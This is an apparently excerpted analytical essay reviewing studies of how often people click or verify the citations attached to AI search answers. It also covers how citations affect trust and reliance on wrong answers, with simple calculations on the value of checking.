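In March 2025, 900 American adults let the Pew Research Center track their web browsing. They made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) classified what each person did immediately after visiting a results page.

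| Next action | Pages with an Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | not applicable |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The same percentages had already appeared in Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears* (2025). Both publications use the same panel, month and searches, so they count as one piece of evidence. The later paper adds a statistical model that controls for the wording of the query and each person's habits, and the differences in clicks and ended sessions remained. The data are still observational, however, and Google shows Overviews mainly for longer searches and questions, after which people may need to click less anyway.

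The 1% is also approximate. The researchers reran the searches in April to see which sources the Overviews cited, and they tracked only the first three. They would have missed someone who opened the fifth source, or who ran another search before opening the first. But they counted a click on a link that appeared in both the Overview and the ordinary results as a click on the Overview. The true share could be somewhat higher or lower but is unlikely to be large.

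People click much more in some other settings. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched the Washington Post's website in late 2024. The newspaper showed some of them, chosen at random, an AI answer that cited up to five articles and appeared above the usual results. About 14% of their searches led to a click on a cited article, and the share leading to a click on an ordinary result was 21 percentage points lower than in the group without AI answers. But people who search a newspaper's archive usually want to read articles, so many of the clicks on cited articles were probably not made to check the answer.

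Students told to judge the accuracy of answers also opened few sources. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 12 undergraduates using nine conversational systems. The instructions did not mention references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over references and clicking them, at about 22% and 12%. Average satisfaction was nonetheless above 4 out of 5 for most systems. Twelve students are too few to compare the systems reliably, and the versions date from July 2025, but the low rates fit the browsing data.

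### Checks that leave no click

People can check an answer without clicking its citations. *SearchLog* (2026), which describes a tool for recording searches in laboratory studies, points out that people can read and use information on the results page, so click logs miss part of what they do. Readers might compare an Overview with the snippets below it, or notice that an answer contradicts itself. In one experiment, a wrong answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half.

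People also check answers without using the links a chatbot supplies. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, along with chatbot answers that were right half the time. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or use any other tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. On every question, 82 people opened at least one page that was not an AI tool, while 63 opened none on any question. Only 1% of those pages came from links the chatbot supplied, so a log of citation clicks would have missed nearly all of this checking.

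The 1% partly reflects the experiment's design, because every question came with a button that opened a Google search. Participants also knew that the extension was recording them, which may have led them to check more than usual. But the experiment still shows that people can check answers a lot while rarely clicking citations.

It also shows that participants were no more likely to open other pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They were more likely to do so if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, and much less likely if they generally trusted chatbots. Opening ordinary web pages was not associated with better answers, although consulting another AI tool was. Web search may have helped less than usual here, because Yazan and colleagues had taken the wrong answers from common but misleading search results.

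Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's browser. When participants checked facts, they often turned to the same sources that Copilot had used. Checking this way can reveal that Copilot misread a page, but not that the page itself is wrong.

### Answers not worth checking

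Many answers do not justify a check. At the speed and catch rate that Irons and colleagues measured for short passages, a check takes 33 seconds and catches about 81% of errors. If 11% of claims are unsupported, then:

time per error caught = 33 / (0.11 × 0.81) ≈ 370 seconds

Checking a claim is worthwhile only if missing an error would be worse for the user than losing about six minutes. A user who already half-remembers the answer has less reason to check it. The 1% in the browsing data is an average over all searches with an Overview, so it does not measure how often people open a source when the answer matters.

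### A lower burden and a skipped check

A citation can save a user time in two ways. It can lead straight to the right paragraph, so the user can check the answer against the source faster without missing more errors. Or it can reassure the user enough that they never open the source, which saves more time but means they catch only the errors they can recognise without it.

A pharmacist who needs a dosage limit saves time by opening the cited paragraph instead of searching the guideline, and saves a little more by using the assistant's figure unchecked. Browsing data cannot distinguish these cases from each other or from a harmless question. A session that ends after an Overview looks the same whether the answer was right or wrong. To tell such sessions apart, researchers need to know which answers are wrong and record whether people accept them.

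### An experiment with eight kinds of answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did this with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta's answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. Each person saw each of the eight combinations once. The explanation was a paragraph of supporting detail, such as population figures for the question about Brazil.

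In the table, the first figure in each cell is for right answers and the second is for wrong ones.

| What Theta gave | People who agreed | Minutes spent | People who clicked a source | Confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% / 78.2% | 1.05 / 0.89 | not applicable | 4.55 / 4.92 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% / 82.8% | 1.08 / 1.05 | not applicable | 5.26 / 5.47 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% / 68.2% | 1.24 / 1.39 | 28.2% / 27.9% | 5.50 / 5.43 |
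| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% / 76.9% | 1.30 / 1.44 | 25.0% / 22.1% | 5.83 / 5.61 |

When answers came without an explanation, adding sources cut users' agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and raised their agreement with right ones by about six. Users also spent half a minute longer on wrong answers that had sources, possibly because some found a conflict and tried to resolve it. Explanations, by contrast, increased agreement with both right and wrong answers.

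Even with sources, more than two-thirds of people accepted the wrong answer. This was partly because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. The wrong answer usually seemed more plausible, so people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones when they had no other information.

Whether people answer more accurately with sources alone or with both sources and an explanation depends on how often the AI is right. With sources alone, people are 8.7 percentage points more accurate when Theta is wrong and 6.5 points less accurate when it is right. Theta was right 50% of the time. If these differences stayed the same as the AI became more reliable, sources alone would give better overall accuracy only until the AI was right about 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, people would answer about 69% of questions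 correctly with sources alone and 74% with both.

### The people who clicked

Each participant saw sources on four questions. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source, while 45 clicked one on all four questions. This resembles the chatbot experiment, in which some people always checked and others never did.

When Theta was wrong but supplied sources, people who clicked at least one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who clicked none. Without sources, the figure was 19.5%. People who clicked also spent about twice as long, 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08, averaged over right and wrong answers. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from the kind of person who clicks. Those who clicked still answered incorrectly 63% of the time, perhaps because the page they opened did not settle the question or they did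 not read far enough.

The experiment tested sources under favorable conditions. The links came from Perplexity, and all the pages were real, relevant to the question and generally accurate, whereas in deployed systems a substantial share of cited pages do not support the claim. The answers came from models available in mid-2024, and Kim and colleagues elicited the wrong ones by asking the models why the wrong answer was correct. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, as the one about Brazil did. People agreed with those 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent ones. When a current model makes a mistake unprompted, its explanation may contain fewer such contradictions.

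### Random citations and broken links

Two other experiments suggest that even worthless citations can increase trust. Both asked people how much they trusted an answer, whereas Kim and colleagues recorded whether people adopted it.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ten questions of their choice. GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences, with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to pages that a Google search had found for the answer, while others got citations to pages found for other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

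Answers with citations received higher trust ratings than answers without them, even when the citations were random, although valid citations raised trust more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The effect was small, with the number of citations accounting for less than 1% of the variation in ratings, as calculated from the published test statistic.

The study's design helps explain why random citations raised trust. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and its web address appeared only when the participant hovered over it. Participants checked citations this way on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. On the other answers, a random citation looked the same as a valid one. The lower ratings for random citations must therefore come from the few answers that people checked, from what those checks taught them about later answers, or from chance differences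 between the groups.

People who checked a citation also trusted the answer less. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from a theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them, so people check when they are already suspicious. But finding an irrelevant address in the citation could also have made them suspicious, and the correlation doesn't show whether the checking or the suspicion came first.

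Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 American adults in spring 2024. Participants rated Google's AI-written responses to nine searches on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The text was the same for everyone, but 785 people saw it with clickable references and 814 saw it without references or other additions.

References raised average trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale. The effect is statistically significant but tiny, less than a tenth of the standard deviation of the ratings. To test whether link quality mattered, Li and Aral altered one reference in each of seven responses. Five of the altered links were broken, and two led to an irrelevant page. Each participant saw the altered link in three of the seven responses, chosen at random. Trust in those responses was 0.021 points lower, a difference that is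 not statistically significant.

This result is weaker evidence of trust in wrong links than it may seem, because each altered response had only one bad link and its text was unchanged. A reader who tried one of the good links would have had no reason to lower their rating. Participants spent about six seconds longer on each page that had references, but the researchers found no sign that participants noticed the bad links, even on the first response, where they spent the most time.

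In the same experiment, another group saw coloured highlights on statements with conflicting evidence online and, in some versions, on statements with supporting evidence. The highlights lowered trust by 0.157 points on average, more than references had raised it.

### Telling users what the source shows

With links, users must open a page to learn whether it supports the answer, but a system can instead display that information next to the answer. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested this with 21 crowd workers and 30 questions. For each question, workers chose which of two answers they trusted more. One answer drew on relevant passages and covered the subject well, while the other came from the model's memory or covered only one aspect.

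The workers then saw the same pair again with one of three kinds of explanation:

- a list of supporting passages, or a notice that the answer had no traceable source
- links from individual statements to passages, or a notice that the statements could not be reliably checked
- a notice that the answer covered several aspects of the subject, or that it left out important ones

Workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons (28%) without explanations and in 165 (55%) with them. In 69 comparisons, they switched from the worse answer to the better one. The other gains came from comparisons in which they had first expressed no preference.

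Kim and colleagues tested explanations from Theta that supported its answer whether or not it was right. The explanations in this experiment described where the answer came from and were always truthful, including about the weaker answer's defects. A real system would need an accurate checker to write them, and a false explanation could lead users away from a good answer.

Other features of the experiment probably exaggerate the effect. Workers made their second choice immediately after the first, with only the explanation added, so they could easily guess what the researchers expected. Six people completed every set of questions, supplying 180 of the 300 comparisons. Even with an explicit notice about the weaker answer, workers failed to choose the better one 45% of the time. Some preferred an answer that was clearer or gave more practical advice. Others thought sources were irrelevant to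 a subjective question, such as which Marvel film is best.

### Why sources can both help and mislead

The results are compatible. Real and relevant sources can reduce over-reliance among people who open them. For people who don't, a link can still make an answer seem more reliable without giving them any new information about whether it is right. Seymour and colleagues found that their Copilot users considered answers with citations more trustworthy but didn't feel a need to check them.

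People who trust answers more don't necessarily accept more wrong ones. In the experiment with Theta, sources raised people's confidence, but when the answer was wrong, people who didn't click the sources were slightly more accurate (24.2%) than people who saw no sources (19.5%). That difference may be due to chance or to who chose to click, but it doesn't support the idea that unopened links did harm. In the NASA experiment with PaperTrail, trust also changed without a matching change in how much people relied on the text. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that unopened citations do harm.

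The net effect on wrong answers depends on how many people open the sources:

change in wrong answers caught = u × g − (1 − u) × h

u is the share of people who open a source. g is the increase in the share of wrong answers they catch, and h is the decrease among people who don't open one. Suppose that clicking caused the whole difference in accuracy between people who clicked and people who saw no sources, which is generous. Then g is 17.5 percentage points. If a quarter of people click, as in the experiment with Theta, sources reduce errors overall as long as h is below 5.8 points. If only 1% click, as in the browsing data, h must be below about 0.2 points.

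At a click rate of 1%, the benefit from clicking is so small that almost any increase in complacency would cancel it. Nobody has measured h in everyday use, and a trust rating cannot be converted into it. The formula also leaves out people who check elsewhere.

### What a few checks can establish

In the bowel programme, a positive stool test can lead to a diagnosis only after a follow-up examination. Written answers don't require a check by default, so users can act on a claim that nobody has checked, and unchecked claims look the same as checked ones.

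Suppose a system produces 100,000 claims, 11% of them unsupported, and users check a random 1% of the claims and catch 81% of the unsupported ones they check. They check 1,000 claims, of which 110 are unsupported, and catch about 89. Roughly 10,900 unsupported claims remain, and the error rate among the 99,000 unchecked claims is still 11%. Making each check faster or more accurate would hardly change this, and even perfect checks would catch only 110 of the 11,000 unsupported claims.

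An operator can still measure how well the system works by checking a small number of claims. If the operator picks 300 claims at random and finds 33 unsupported, the overall rate is probably between about 7% and 15%. If the operator finds none, the rate is probably below 1%. The operator can use these results to compare two versions of a system, or to stop using one that is too unreliable. But the results do not identify the unsupported claims outside the sample, so a patient who asks about one dose can learn only how likely the answer is to be unsupported.

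Checks by users are a poor substitute for a random sample, because they depend on who is asking and how much that person already trusts the system. They are more useful for answers that many people see. If each reader has a 1% chance of checking an error and an 80% chance of catching it after checking, the first catch comes, on average, with the 125th reader. Later readers benefit only if that person reports the mistake and the operator corrects it. An answer that a model writes for a single user has no later readers, and that user's check may be the only one it gets.
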